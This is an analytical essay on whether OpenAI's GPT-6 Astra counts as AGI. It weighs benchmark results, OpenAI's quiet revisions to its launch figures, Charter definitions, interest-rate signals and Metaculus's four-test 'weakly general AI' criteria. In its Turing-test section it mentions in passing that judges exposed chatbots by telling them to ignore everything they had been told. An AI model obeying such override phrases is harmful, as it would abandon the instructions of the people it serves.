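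An average can hide a big improvement in one ability, so the flat index doesn't contradict the ARC-AGI-3 result. But it fits poorly with Brockman's suggestion that AGI began with "about this model". If Astra is AGI and the index fairly measures general ability, Sol must have been AGI or very close to it, and Fable 5.1 has a stronger claim to being AGI than either. Anyone who singles out Astra has to explain which of its abilities made the difference and why the index doesn't reflect it.

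Workplace tasks are more directly relevant to OpenAI's own definition of AGI. Artificial Analysis runs a test called GDPval-AA v2, adapted from an OpenAI dataset of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Astra about 45 Elo points below Sol on this test, which means that Astra's work would be expected to win about 44% of comparisons with Sol's. The decline is modest, but it is surprising for a model that supposedly marks the arrival of AGI.

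Astra took 24 turns per task at maximum effort, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1. It may have stopped too soon, in which case a different setup might help. Astra did better than Sol on two other work-related tests. It scored 69% to Sol's 60% on automated business workflows, and it met every criterion in 31% of attempts at questions about professional documents, compared with 27% for Sol.

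Artificial Analysis has since revised its index, so the score of 57 on its page *GPT-6 Astra* isn't comparable with the original 61. On the same page, Artificial Analysis recommends a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### The revised launch figures

OpenAI also changed several numbers in its launch post after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived versions of the page and found that some changes made Astra look better, or Anthropic's models worse. In the version of the post from 5 September, the most striking changes had disappeared:

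| Result | First version, 3 September | Later on 3 September | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Sol's hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Fable 5.1 on very hard mathematics | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| Sol on very hard mathematics | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Sol on recent software flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

OpenAI told Forlini that scores on most tests vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions to get the best score. They also complained that OpenAI's technical document on Astra didn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Vincent Sunn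 Chen, who leads research on testing at Snorkel AI, said that late changes are common because companies are still adjusting the model and the test setup, but that they should explain what they changed.

OpenAI gave journalists a draft with an ARC-AGI-3 score of 98.6%, then published 99.9%. These match ARC Prize's results for maximum and high effort, respectively, so OpenAI probably switched to the better run. It does disclose that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". This may be standard practice in marketing a model, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a system had passed a threshold, since a company could keep trying settings until one passed.

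The revisions don't weaken the ARC-AGI-3 result much, because ARC Prize measured and published it independently. They matter more for the tests that OpenAI ran itself, because outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of those tests.

### Applying OpenAI's Charter to Astra

Neither Brockman nor Huang tied his claim to OpenAI's Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Astra meets some parts of that definition better than others.

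Astra has a partial claim to being "highly autonomous". Given a goal, it can fill in forms, research a topic or install software with little supervision. On a test of computer use, it scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. But Astra scored only 41.4% on the version of a business-workflow test that OpenAI reported, so an employer would have to check its work or be ready to take over. OpenAI has also trained Astra to wait for the user before consequential decisions. This caution is sensible and is little evidence of what the model could do alone, but it makes the product on sale less autonomous than it might be.

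The Charter refers to "systems" and doesn't require a bare model. The Next Web objects that an assembled system scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, while the product on sale is a model. But any developer can use the features that make up the adapter.

There is little evidence on whether Astra can "outperform humans". Nearly all the scores in the launch post compare it with other AI models. ARC-AGI-3 is an exception, but it tests performance on games that people aren't paid to play.

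Mathematics provides a better example. For more than a decade, the best result on gaps between prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that bound to 240, and OpenAI says Astra helped lower it to 186. This is the kind of invention Altman had called "AGI-like", and it suggests that Astra can contribute to frontier research in at least one field.

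The published evidence does not support the claim on "most economically valuable work". OpenAI left GDPval, its own test of such work, out of the launch tables, and Astra did worse than its predecessor on a version adapted by Artificial Analysis. Even a good result would compare finished tasks rather than whole jobs, and would not measure manual work. The public version of Astra also refuses some advanced cybersecurity tasks that people are paid to do. Tech Trenches, a personal blog, also concluded that nothing at the launch showed that Astra had met the Charter's definition.

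### How critics and supporters replied

Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, which Huang plainly did. The complaint about definitions is decisive, because nobody could check Huang's claim without one.

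Analysts at the consultancy Forrester replied that they did have a definition and that Astra met it. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* applies criteria that Forrester published in August 2025, which require an AGI to teach itself, collaborate and build its own tools. It places Astra at the first of four stages, "competent AGI". The analysts also accuse Marcus of moving the goalposts towards superintelligence with a list of demanding tasks he drew up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. One of the tasks is writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which is indeed beyond most well-educated adults.

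Forrester deserves credit for setting its criteria first, but its threshold is very low. Its first stage covers a system that works "within a specific domain" under close supervision, which many people would call a good narrow tool. Forrester itself says that Astra barely meets two of the three criteria and that models collaborate unreliably.

Forrester's evidence for tool-building is also weaker than it looks. Forrester says Astra wrote its own software libraries during ARC-AGI-3 without being told to. Astra did this in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which gave it a place to run its own code, so ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

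Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This was a prediction, since he hadn't named an example. Under Chollet's criterion, a single such failure would be enough to rule out AGI.

Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, doesn't believe Astra is AGI, arguing that no definition is stable enough to judge it by. But if there is no adequate definition, nobody can say that Astra isn't AGI either.

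### Would interest rates show that AGI had arrived?

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, proposes looking at financial markets instead, though he told Roytburg that share prices are a poor guide because they reflect too many things at once. On the first trading day after Huang's post, Nvidia fell 2% while CoreWeave, a company heavily exposed to OpenAI, rose 15%, so both believers and sceptics could find support in that day's prices.

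Halperin prefers real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, and companies that expect a boom want to borrow more to invest in it. Both push rates up. Economists often write the relationship as

$$r = \rho + \theta g$$

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how impatient people are, *g* is expected growth, and *θ* measures how quickly extra income loses its value to people as they get richer. Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real rates, which amounts to setting *θ* to 1. If investors came to expect growth of 10% a year instead of 2%, real rates should therefore rise by about eight points.

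Nothing like that happened when OpenAI released Astra. Real rates had risen by three or four percentage points since 2021. Halperin attributes part of that rise to technology companies' enormous investments in AI, but he says Astra added little. He also cites a finding by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi that long-term US government bond yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases and stayed lower for weeks. Halperin thinks this suggests investors were disappointed.

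Yields may instead have fallen because investors worried about dangerous AI moved their money into government bonds, a possibility Halperin himself notes. The level of real rates is better evidence, since investors who expected AGI to transform the economy soon would presumably already have pushed them far higher.

The test is useful for checking predictions of an economic explosion because it relies on people with money at stake and no company can adjust the result. But it measures investors' expectations, which could be wrong. It also applies only to AGI that greatly increases economic growth. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that AI diffuses slowly, interest rates could stay low for years after a system met Chollet's criterion.

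## How Metaculus defined "weakly general AI"

Brockman and Huang named no threshold when they spoke about Astra, but forecasters on Metaculus had been using a written one for more than six years. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) lists four tests and asks when a single AI system will first pass all of them. The question opened on 18 January 2020, has drawn about 1,800 forecasters, and will stay open until 2200 if no system passes. Metaculus identifies Anthony only by his first name, although he helps decide the result.

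### The four tests

An early copy of Metaculus' question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* describes the tests as "easily completable by a typical college-educated human". In 2020, each test represented an ability that AI systems lacked or had only in part.

The first ability required is to "reliably" pass a Turing test like the one used for the Loebner Prize, at the standard required for a silver medal. The Loebner Prize was an annual contest in which chatbots tried to convince judges that they were human in typed conversations, and no chatbot ever won more than bronze.

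The next requirement, a test of common sense, is a score of 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as the WinoGrande dataset. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun. In "The lorry couldn't get under the bridge because it was too tall", "it" means the lorry, but if the last word were "low" it would mean the bridge. Grammar doesn't show which is meant, so the reader has to know something about lorries and bridges. A program that guesses gets half of these right. "Robust" means that a program can't do much better than guessing just by noticing which words tend to occur together.

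The system must also score at the 75th percentile (600 in 2016) on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. It has to work from images of the pages, so it must read graphs and diagrams as well as do the algebra. Its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams. Three-quarters of students who take the exam score below this level, so "easily" is an exaggeration.

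The last test is Montezuma's Revenge, an old Atari game in which the player explores a maze of rooms, collects keys and avoids traps. The system has to learn the game and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. Points are so rare that a program learns almost nothing by pressing buttons at random. The time limit makes this the test closest to Chollet's idea of intelligence, since a program that needs 1,000 hours fails however well it ends up playing. The system may use "just visual inputs and standard controls", and it's unclear whether a language model that read a walkthrough during training would break that rule.

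All four results have to come from "a single unified software system". The system should be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem, for example, or name the objects on the screen while it plays. This requirement excludes a chatbot and a separate game-playing program that share only a menu, but it allows a fairly narrow system. A developer could train one language model further on pronoun puzzles, SAT problems and Montezuma's Revenge, and the result would still be one system, even if it were no better at other tasks. The wording doesn't settle whether two copies of a model count as one system if a company trains one to impersonate people and the other to play the game.

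The question resolves if someone demonstrates such a system, or if its developers make a "confident credible statement" that an existing system can meet the criteria. Huang's "AGI has arrived" wouldn't count, since Nvidia didn't develop Astra and he mentioned none of the four tests. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses settle it by majority vote. The resolution date is the day someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, which may be long before anyone agrees that it qualified.

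### How "AGI" became "weakly general AI"

The question originally asked about AGI outright, as the title of the early copy shows. In that version, Metaculus acknowledged that AGI is hard to define precisely and described the four tests as "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than the one in its question about parity between human and machine intelligence.

The question's title had changed to "weakly general AI" by January 2023, when Lifeboat Foundation's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2023) reposted the question. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the full text from a copy made in March 2023. By then, "AI system" had replaced "an artificial general intelligence" and the remark about a lower bar had gone, but the wording of the tests was unchanged.

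Metaculus doesn't seem to have explained the change. Most likely, it needed to distinguish the older question from a harder one, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The harder question opened in August 2020, and its web address repeats the older question's original title.

The early copy of the question and the March 2023 copy both include the limit on SAT exams. Some later quotations omit it, but people shorten the criteria when they quote them, so this is weak evidence that Metaculus dropped it. The limit could matter a great deal, because a company that trains a model on much of the public web could hardly avoid including more than nine SAT exams, and it has commercial reasons not to disclose its training data. A model might solve the mathematics problems easily, yet there might be no way to show that it met the condition.

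The new title didn't stop people from misreading the question. The Decoder's mid-2023 article *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes weak AGI as able to do all the tasks that a typical college graduate can do easily. That reverses the definition, which lists four tasks that such a graduate can do easily. Forecasters may make the same mistake and give a date for their own idea of AGI, and nobody knows how many do.

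### What counts as a Loebner-style test

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a blog post from May 2023, argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four tests because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who finds a weak point can keep asking about it, whereas the questions on an SAT paper are fixed. Through 2018, the finals had four judges, four chatbots and four humans. In each of four rounds, each judge questioned one chatbot and one human for 25 minutes. To win silver, a chatbot had to fool half the judges.

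Under that rule, even a perfect imitation of a person would miss the medal in nearly one contest out of three. The judges could only guess, so each would be wrong half the time, and the chance of fooling at least two out of four would be 11 in 16, or about 69%. Metaculus requires a system to pass "reliably" but doesn't say how many contests it must win.

A chatbot can also reveal that it is a machine by knowing too much. Steve Worswick, who created the chatbot that won bronze in 2018, pointed out that a machine that knows the exact population of Norway doesn't seem human. A chatbot can also reveal itself by refusing to discuss chemical weapons and adding a short lecture. For a model to pass the test, somebody has to build or prompt a version that hides what it knows and pretends to be a person, and few companies have a commercial reason to do that.

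The choice of judges matters at least as much. Metaculus' administrators noted that Loebner judges had put Winograd schemas to the chatbots, and concluded that the condition means an adversarial test with "reasonably well informed judges". That fairly describes the later contests, but not the first, in 1991. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* reports that the organisers found judges for it through a newspaper job advertisement and chose people with "no special expertise in computer science". A chatbot that fools members of the public would have a good case for meeting the condition under the 1991 arrangements, but a poor one under the administrators' reading.

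The author didn't require an actual Loebner Prize silver medal, which avoided a problem with Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021). That question depended on the medal being awarded, but it opened two years after the last contest. It attracted five forecasters and resolved as ambiguous.

### The stronger questions

The question about the first "general AI system" opened on 23 August 2020, seven months after the weaker one. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves a copy of it from March 2026. The question allows any test "completable by at least some humans", which sets a much higher standard for the AI than the weaker question's tests, which a typical graduate must find "easily completable". The forecaster Matthew Barnett later wrote a third question, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test* (2022), which he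 thought defined AGI more clearly than an earlier question on the site.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI | Barnett's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | January 2020 | August 2020 | July 2022 |
| Conversation | Loebner-style, by text | Two hours, with text, images and audio | At least two hours, with expert judges |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Pronoun puzzles, SAT mathematics | Expert questions in many fields, programming | No separate test |
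| Learning a new task | Montezuma's Revenge | No separate test | No separate test |
| Physical skill | None | Assembling a model car | None |

The car is a 1:8 scale Ferrari that the system must assemble from written instructions, using suitable robotic hardware. The expert questions come from a dataset by Hendrycks and others, and the pass mark is an average of 90% across all its subjects. Very few people could score that high, because they would need to know law, medicine and physics. Andy Matuschak, a researcher who publishes his working notes, thought this threshold was closer to a weak superintelligence than to AGI. He was already willing to call GPT-4 a "weak, slow, amnesiac AGI".

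The strong definition differs from the weak one mainly in requiring physical skill, expert knowledge and the ability to pass a much longer interrogation. But it has no equivalent of the weak definition's Montezuma's Revenge test, so a system could in principle meet the strong definition and fail the weak one because it was slow to learn an unfamiliar game.

The strong question also gives its judges more power. According to *When will the first general AI system*, a betting market that copies its rules, a committee of the author and two AI experts can resolve it by majority vote, without needing a demonstration or a developer's statement. Unlike the weak question's panel, the committee doesn't have to wait for a dispute about a particular system. This reduces the risk of repeating the North Korean missile problem, where everyone knew what had happened but the required confirmation never came.

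Barnett relied on conversation alone, but made the test harder to pass by luck or because of careless judging. The judges and the humans competing with the AI must all be experts in how current AI systems fail, and the human competitors must try to prove they are human. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least a fifth of its human competitors. With five competitors, this means at least half the judges must think one of the humans is most likely to be the AI. Each judge would pick out a perfect imitator only one time in six, so with four judges it would pass about 98% of the time. This rule is much better than the Loebner one, under which the same machine would fail in nearly a third of contests.

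In October 2025 the median for Barnett's question was May 2029, while the strong question's was June 2033. Barnett's question has the stricter Turing test, so that test can't explain why the strong question's median is four years later. The strong question's model car task is the obvious possible explanation. The comparison is rough, though, because only 175 people had answered Barnett's question, compared with about 1,800 for the strong question.

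### Why the median moved later, then earlier

The early medians in the table below come from The Decoder's article, and the later ones from dated copies of Metaculus pages, including *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The third column shows the time from each forecast to its median date for weak AGI.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | Time until then | General AI |
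|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 years | Not yet open |
| Mid-2022 | October 2042 | 20 years | Mid-2057 |
| Mid-2023 | January 2026 | 2½ years | October 2031 |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 months | July 2032 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 months | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 months | February 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 25 months | October 2032 |
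| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10 months | 8 November 2030 |

The median date on Metaculus changed most between mid-2022 and mid-2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared and it shifted earlier by nearly 17 years. At one point it was 18 October 2025, according to *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025*, another betting market. One person there bet against weak AGI arriving by the end of 2025 because of Montezuma's Revenge and the "unified" requirement. By the end of 2024 the median had moved later, to 21 October 2027, and it was almost the same a year after that.

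From October 2025 to July 2026 it moved ten months later, although AI systems were plainly improving. Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose forecasters think there is the same chance *h* every month that a system will pass. The median wait is then the number of months *m* for which

$$(1-h)^m = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

With *h* at 2.8%, *m* is about 24 months. If no system passes in a month, the wait is still 24 months, so the median date moves a month later. The actual forecast behaved almost exactly like this. The date could slip without forecasters becoming more pessimistic, but better systems should have raised the monthly chance, and apparently they didn't.

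A general loss of faith in AI probably wasn't the reason, because over the same nine months the median for the strong question moved eight months earlier. Something specific to the weak question probably held back its forecast. The most plausible explanation is that progress in AI was no longer the main obstacle. A better model doesn't bring the date much closer if nobody builds a version that impersonates people, finds informed judges for it and has the same system play an old Atari game. The administrators' strict reading of the Loebner condition and the limit on SAT exams would have had a similar effect.

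Metaculus also lets users post and vote on factors that might change the forecast, but these are little help. In October 2025, the top factor on Anthony's question was a Chinese war with Taiwan, labelled as making weak AGI come earlier. Another factor was an AI becoming an art student in Vienna.

After July 2026, the median forecast moved earlier by almost a year for the weak AGI question and by about two years for the strong one. OpenAI released Astra in that period, and its success at learning unfamiliar games on ARC-AGI-3 is directly relevant to the Montezuma test. The release may have contributed to the change, but Metaculus gives no reason for it.

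On 26 October, Metaculus put the lower quartile of its latest forecast at 23 September 2026, more than a month in the past. Forecasters were in effect giving a 25% chance that somebody had publicly described a qualifying system by that September date. This is coherent because the question resolves to the date of that description. Some of the 25% may also come from people who haven't updated their forecasts for a while.

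### Questions that start their clock from weak AGI

Other Metaculus questions use weak AGI as a starting point. In one, forecasters predict how many months will pass between a weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. The median was 42.2 months in the copy from before December 2024, 32.8 in October 2025 and 28.1 in October 2026. The middle half of the October 2026 forecast ran from about eight months to almost ten years. A related question is about a superintelligent "oracle", and its median in the oldest of those copies was 19.7 months. Another uses only the "silver Turing test" as its starting point, and its 41 forecasters gave a median of 1.33 years until an AGI follows.

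An error in the starting date carries over into these forecasts. If the panel ruled in 2028 that a system from September 2026 had met the criteria, the wait for superintelligence would have begun more than a year before anyone knew it.

Adding the median of 28.1 months to September 2027 puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first "general AI system". Medians don't strictly add up like this, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question. The order is strange but possible, since an AI could outthink everyone before it had robotic hands that could build a toy Ferrari, as the "general AI system" question requires.

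Metaculus also has questions about the world "five years after AGI". The median forecast for one of them is that only 39.7% of the US population will be in work. The titles use "AGI" without specifying the weak or strong version. Based on the October medians, five years after AGI would be 2032 for the weak version and 2035 for the strong one.

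## Whether any system has met the weakly general AI criteria

In March 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, suggested on X that AI had passed every part of Metaculus' definition except the Atari game. Drawing on a post by Stefan Schubert, he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, according to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026). The article treats these as points for discussion rather than verified results, which is sensible because at least one of the three passes looks wrong.

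### The Turing test

Mollick's claim about GPT-4.5 rests on a study that first circulated in 2025. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each game, a judge had up to five minutes to exchange messages with two hidden partners, one human and one machine, and then said which was human. Participants took turns as judge and hidden human. A typical game had eight messages.

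Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of its games when its prompt told it to act like a young, introverted person who was familiar with internet culture and used slang. When the prompt told it to convince the judge that it was human but didn't describe a persona, its share fell to 36%, which was not significantly better than that of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot.

Jones and Bergen don't think the persona prompt undermines the result, since every program needs instructions and a developer could train the same behaviour into a model. This seems right for Metaculus' purposes, because a prompt doesn't change the underlying model, so the same system could stop using slang and take the SAT. Jones also told UC San Diego that it is "relatively easy" to prompt models to be indistinguishable from people.

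Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 people and a fixed 15 minutes per game. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges took GPT-5 for the human in 89 of 150 games, or 59%. They took ELIZA for the human in 17% of its games, which shows that they were paying some attention.

Metaculus requires a system to meet the standard for the Loebner Prize's silver medal, which required a chatbot to fool half the judges. According to IOL's *UK university holds AI test*, the conversations for that medal would also have been longer than in the ordinary contest.

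| | Loebner finals, 2010 to 2018 | Jones and Bergen, first tests | Jones and Bergen, longer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per game | 25 minutes | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Judges | A small panel, usually four | Students and Prolific workers | Prolific workers |
| Best result | Bronze medal | GPT-4.5, 73% | GPT-5, 59% |

If GPT-5 fooled each Loebner judge 59% of the time, it would fool at least two out of four in about 81% of contests, and would have a slightly better than even chance of doing so in three consecutive contests. It is unclear whether that counts as "reliably", but it is far better than Elbot did in 2008, when it won the bronze medal and fooled three of 12 judges.

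The assumption that Loebner judges would be as easy to fool is doubtful. In the five-minute games, 61% of the conversations included small talk, while only 12% tested knowledge or reasoning. Judges were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried a standard trick for breaking a chatbot's instructions, such as telling it to ignore everything it had been told. Few did this, but an informed judge might well start with it. Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between accuracy and how much people said they knew about language models. This is slight evidence that informed judges could be fooled too, but familiarity with chatbots isn't expertise, and Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts and paying judges for correct answers.

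*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) gives another reason why the choice of judges matters. It reports that a leading model passed a Turing test in Finland, partly because the judges underestimated what AI models could do. Judges with a more accurate idea of current AI might have recognized it as an AI.

Metaculus' administrators read the Loebner condition as requiring reasonably well-informed judges, and by that standard Jones and Bergen's judges weren't good enough. A more lenient reader can fairly say they were, because the contest itself was inconsistent about who judged. Four professors did so in 2013, but the television presenter James May was on the panel in 2014.

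Turing's own paper doesn't settle how hard the test should be. People often cite his claim that an average judge would identify the machine correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a prediction about machines around the year 2000. His actual criterion was that judges should be wrong as often with a machine as when telling a man from a woman.

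Nobody can now settle the question by entering a model for the Loebner Prize, because the last contest took place in 2019. That contest wasn't a Turing test, since the organisers had by then dropped the human competitors.

### Winograd schemas

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 reports scores below the threshold for the common-sense test, although Mollick credits the model with passing it. Metaculus requires 90% on a robust set of pronoun puzzles, such as WinoGrande. GPT-3's best score on the original collection of 273 Winograd schemas was 89.7%. On WinoGrande, which is harder, it scored 77.7% after seeing some worked examples, while people score about 94%.

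GPT-4 came closer, scoring 87.5% on WinoGrande, again with a few worked examples, according to OpenAI's 2023 technical report. Systems trained specifically on WinoGrande's practice questions had already beaten 90%, but they couldn't hold a conversation or play a game.

A leading model in late 2026 could very likely do better than GPT-4. Still, scores on an old public test become less informative each year because the questions spread across the web. OpenAI found 132 of the original schemas in GPT-3's training data, although in a different format, and the model did 2.6% worse on the schemas that OpenAI's check didn't flag. The effect was small, but large enough to matter for a model within a point of the threshold.

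Somebody could easily write a few hundred new puzzles, whose answers no model could have memorised. A current model's score on them would be much better evidence than a 95% score on the public set.

### SAT mathematics

GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, which is about the 89th percentile, according to the same technical report. Metaculus requires only the 75th percentile. Blockchain.News describes this requirement as "approximately 75% SAT accuracy", but a percentile compares a score with those of other students and doesn't directly measure the share of correct answers.

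GPT-4's score is well above the threshold, and Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics. But Metaculus requires the system to work from images of the exam pages, while OpenAI gave GPT-4 the text of the questions and added images only where a question needed them. Current models read photographed pages well, so a new test could quickly resolve this.

The limit on training data is harder to deal with. OpenAI checked for exam questions that GPT-4 had seen in training, scored the exam with and without them, and reported the lower score, which addresses the worry that the model had memorised the answers. Metaculus, however, requires that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams of any kind. A model trained on 50 old SAT papers, none of which shared a question with the test, would pass OpenAI's check but break Metaculus' rule.

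The rule makes more sense as a test of whether a system can do mathematics without intensive coaching than as a guard against cheating, since a human student who practised on ten past papers wouldn't be cheating. But developers are unlikely to show that they kept within the limit. A strict reader could therefore follow the wording and leave this test open indefinitely, which would be fairly unreasonable for a model that does research-level mathematics.

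### Montezuma's Revenge

The remaining game is Montezuma's Revenge, though Blockchain.News guesses that it is something like Breakout or Space Invaders. In Breakout, each brick the ball knocks out earns points, so a program that presses buttons at random soon learns that some actions are better than others. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player earns no points until they have climbed down a ladder, jumped to a rope, avoided a rolling skull and climbed again to reach the first key.

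DeepMind's 2015 Atari system did very well at Breakout but scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, because random play almost never reaches the key in that game. If reaching it took ten correct moves in a row, each from a choice of eight, a program that chose at random would succeed about once in a billion attempts and learn nothing from the failures. The real game needs more than ten moves, though some mistakes are harmless.

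Specialised programs have since done much better. In 2018, OpenAI researchers built one that was rewarded for reaching screens it predicted poorly, a rough imitation of curiosity. It sometimes found all 24 rooms, but it trained on nearly two billion frames, equivalent to about 9,000 hours at the console's normal speed, and Metaculus allows fewer than 100 hours. Another program, Go-Explore, got further by saving promising positions and returning to them, which the console's controls don't allow. Neither program could read the Winograd schemas that the criteria also include.

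A general model has a large advantage in Montezuma's Revenge because it starts with the knowledge that keys open doors and skulls are dangerous. It might need only a few hours of play. Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 also suggests that it can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, but those games are turn-based, while Montezuma's Revenge runs in real time.

The usual workaround for a model's slowness is to pause the game. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes how an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had Astra play Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game. The software froze the game while Astra decided what to do, then carried out its moves. Astra finished in about 24 hours, using 3,336 tool calls. The video lasts about two hours with the pauses cut out, so on average the model thought for roughly 24 seconds for every two seconds of play,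 which would be too slow to dodge anything without the pauses.

People credit the investor Joey Krug with a run of Astra, also in September 2026, but less is certain about it. Krug reportedly doubted that play with pauses for reasoning met the detailed terms of Metaculus' question. At least one account links him to the Portal run, which Tom's Hardware credits to CozyBlaze, so it is unclear whether Krug made a separate attempt at Montezuma's Revenge. Nobody appears to have published a full record of Astra, or any other general model, exploring all 24 rooms within the limit.

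His doubt is reasonable, but the question's wording can also be read as allowing pauses. It limits the system to the "equivalent" of less than 100 hours of real-time play. Researchers often run Atari games far faster than normal, so the limit probably applies to how much of the game a system has experienced rather than to elapsed time. On this reading, pauses don't count because they add no experience, and a run like CozyBlaze's would be well within the limit even with the thinking time included.

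A strict reader would object that pausing the game for 24 seconds breaks the requirement for "standard controls", since an Atari joystick can't do this and quick reactions are part of what makes the game difficult for people. The Portal setup also gave Astra its character's position, while Metaculus allows "just visual inputs". This information would be easy to remove, but its inclusion shows how an informal run can break the rules unintentionally.

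### Three models and one system

Even if every pass on Mollick's list were sound, the list wouldn't show that any one system had met all the criteria, because the passes belong to three different models. GPT-3 couldn't process images, so it could never have read an exam page or played a game from the screen. OpenAI no longer offers GPT-4.5, which makes it difficult to find out how it would have done on the other tests.

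GPT-4 has the best overall record of the three. It met the SAT criterion and narrowly missed the one for WinoGrande. Jones and Bergen also cite an earlier experiment in which judges took it for human 54% of the time. That experiment used an easier version of the Turing test, in which the judge talks to one partner and has no real person for comparison.

Mollick's list is more persuasive as an argument about newer models. If GPT-4 could beat most students at SAT mathematics in 2023, Astra can surely do so now. This inference is sound, but it doesn't work equally well for all the tests. A better model is usually better at mathematics, whereas seeming human depends on hiding abilities as well as having them. GPT-5 did worse against its judges than GPT-4.5 had, at 59% compared with 76% among Prolific workers. The longer games and new participants could explain the drop, so it doesn't prove that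 newer models are worse imitators, but it does mean that someone has to test each model.

Mollick also said that forecasters on Metaculus now expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT. Whether that is true depends heavily on the pre-ChatGPT date used for comparison, because The Decoder put the median forecast at 2042 as late as mid-2022.

### Being able to pass and showing it

A system may be able to meet Metaculus' criteria for weakly general AI even though the question hasn't resolved. The question resolves when somebody demonstrates a qualifying system, or when the developer states confidently and credibly that its system could pass.

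Suppose that a current model has a 90% chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all four is

$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

If there is also a 50% chance that anyone runs all four tests on that model, the chance of a successful demonstration falls to about 33%. A forecaster could therefore think the model very likely to pass each test and still bet that it won't resolve the question.

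The tests aren't independent, because a model that reasons well tends to do better on all of them. If every model either passed all four or failed all four, the chance of passing all four would be 90%, and the chance of a demonstration would be 45%. Equal odds across the tests are also unrealistic. If the model had a 99% chance on each of three tests and a 50% chance on Montezuma's Revenge, it would pass all four about 49% of the time, and further progress in mathematics would barely raise that chance.

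The 50% chance that anyone will run all the tests is a guess, but money can't be the main obstacle. The Portal run would have cost $571 at OpenAI's list prices, and CozyBlaze covered it with a $200 subscription. Jones and Bergen needed a couple of hundred people for their longer test. A university group could probably run everything except the check on SAT exams, which needs the developer's help. Someone would still need a reason to run all the tests on one model, under rules that the question's author has approved in advance.

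Delayed testing can also change the answer. The question resolves to the date someone first publicly described the qualifying system, so if Astra passed next year, the answer would still be a date in 2026. But companies withdraw old models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 before Jones and Bergen could use it in their longer test. If OpenAI retires Astra and a successor then passes, the question will resolve to the successor's date, even if Astra could have met the criteria.

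### How a strict and a lenient reader would decide

| Requirement | Lenient reader | Strict reader |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Met by GPT-5 with a persona | Not shown with informed judges |
| Winograd schemas | Met, since newer models should beat GPT-4's 87.5% | Not shown by a general model |
| SAT mathematics | Met since GPT-4 | Can't be checked without the training data |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Probably within reach, with pauses | Not shown |
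| One system | Astra could probably do all four | No system has done all four |

A strict reader would clearly leave the question open, because no single system has results on all four tests and two of the conditions may need new evidence from a developer.

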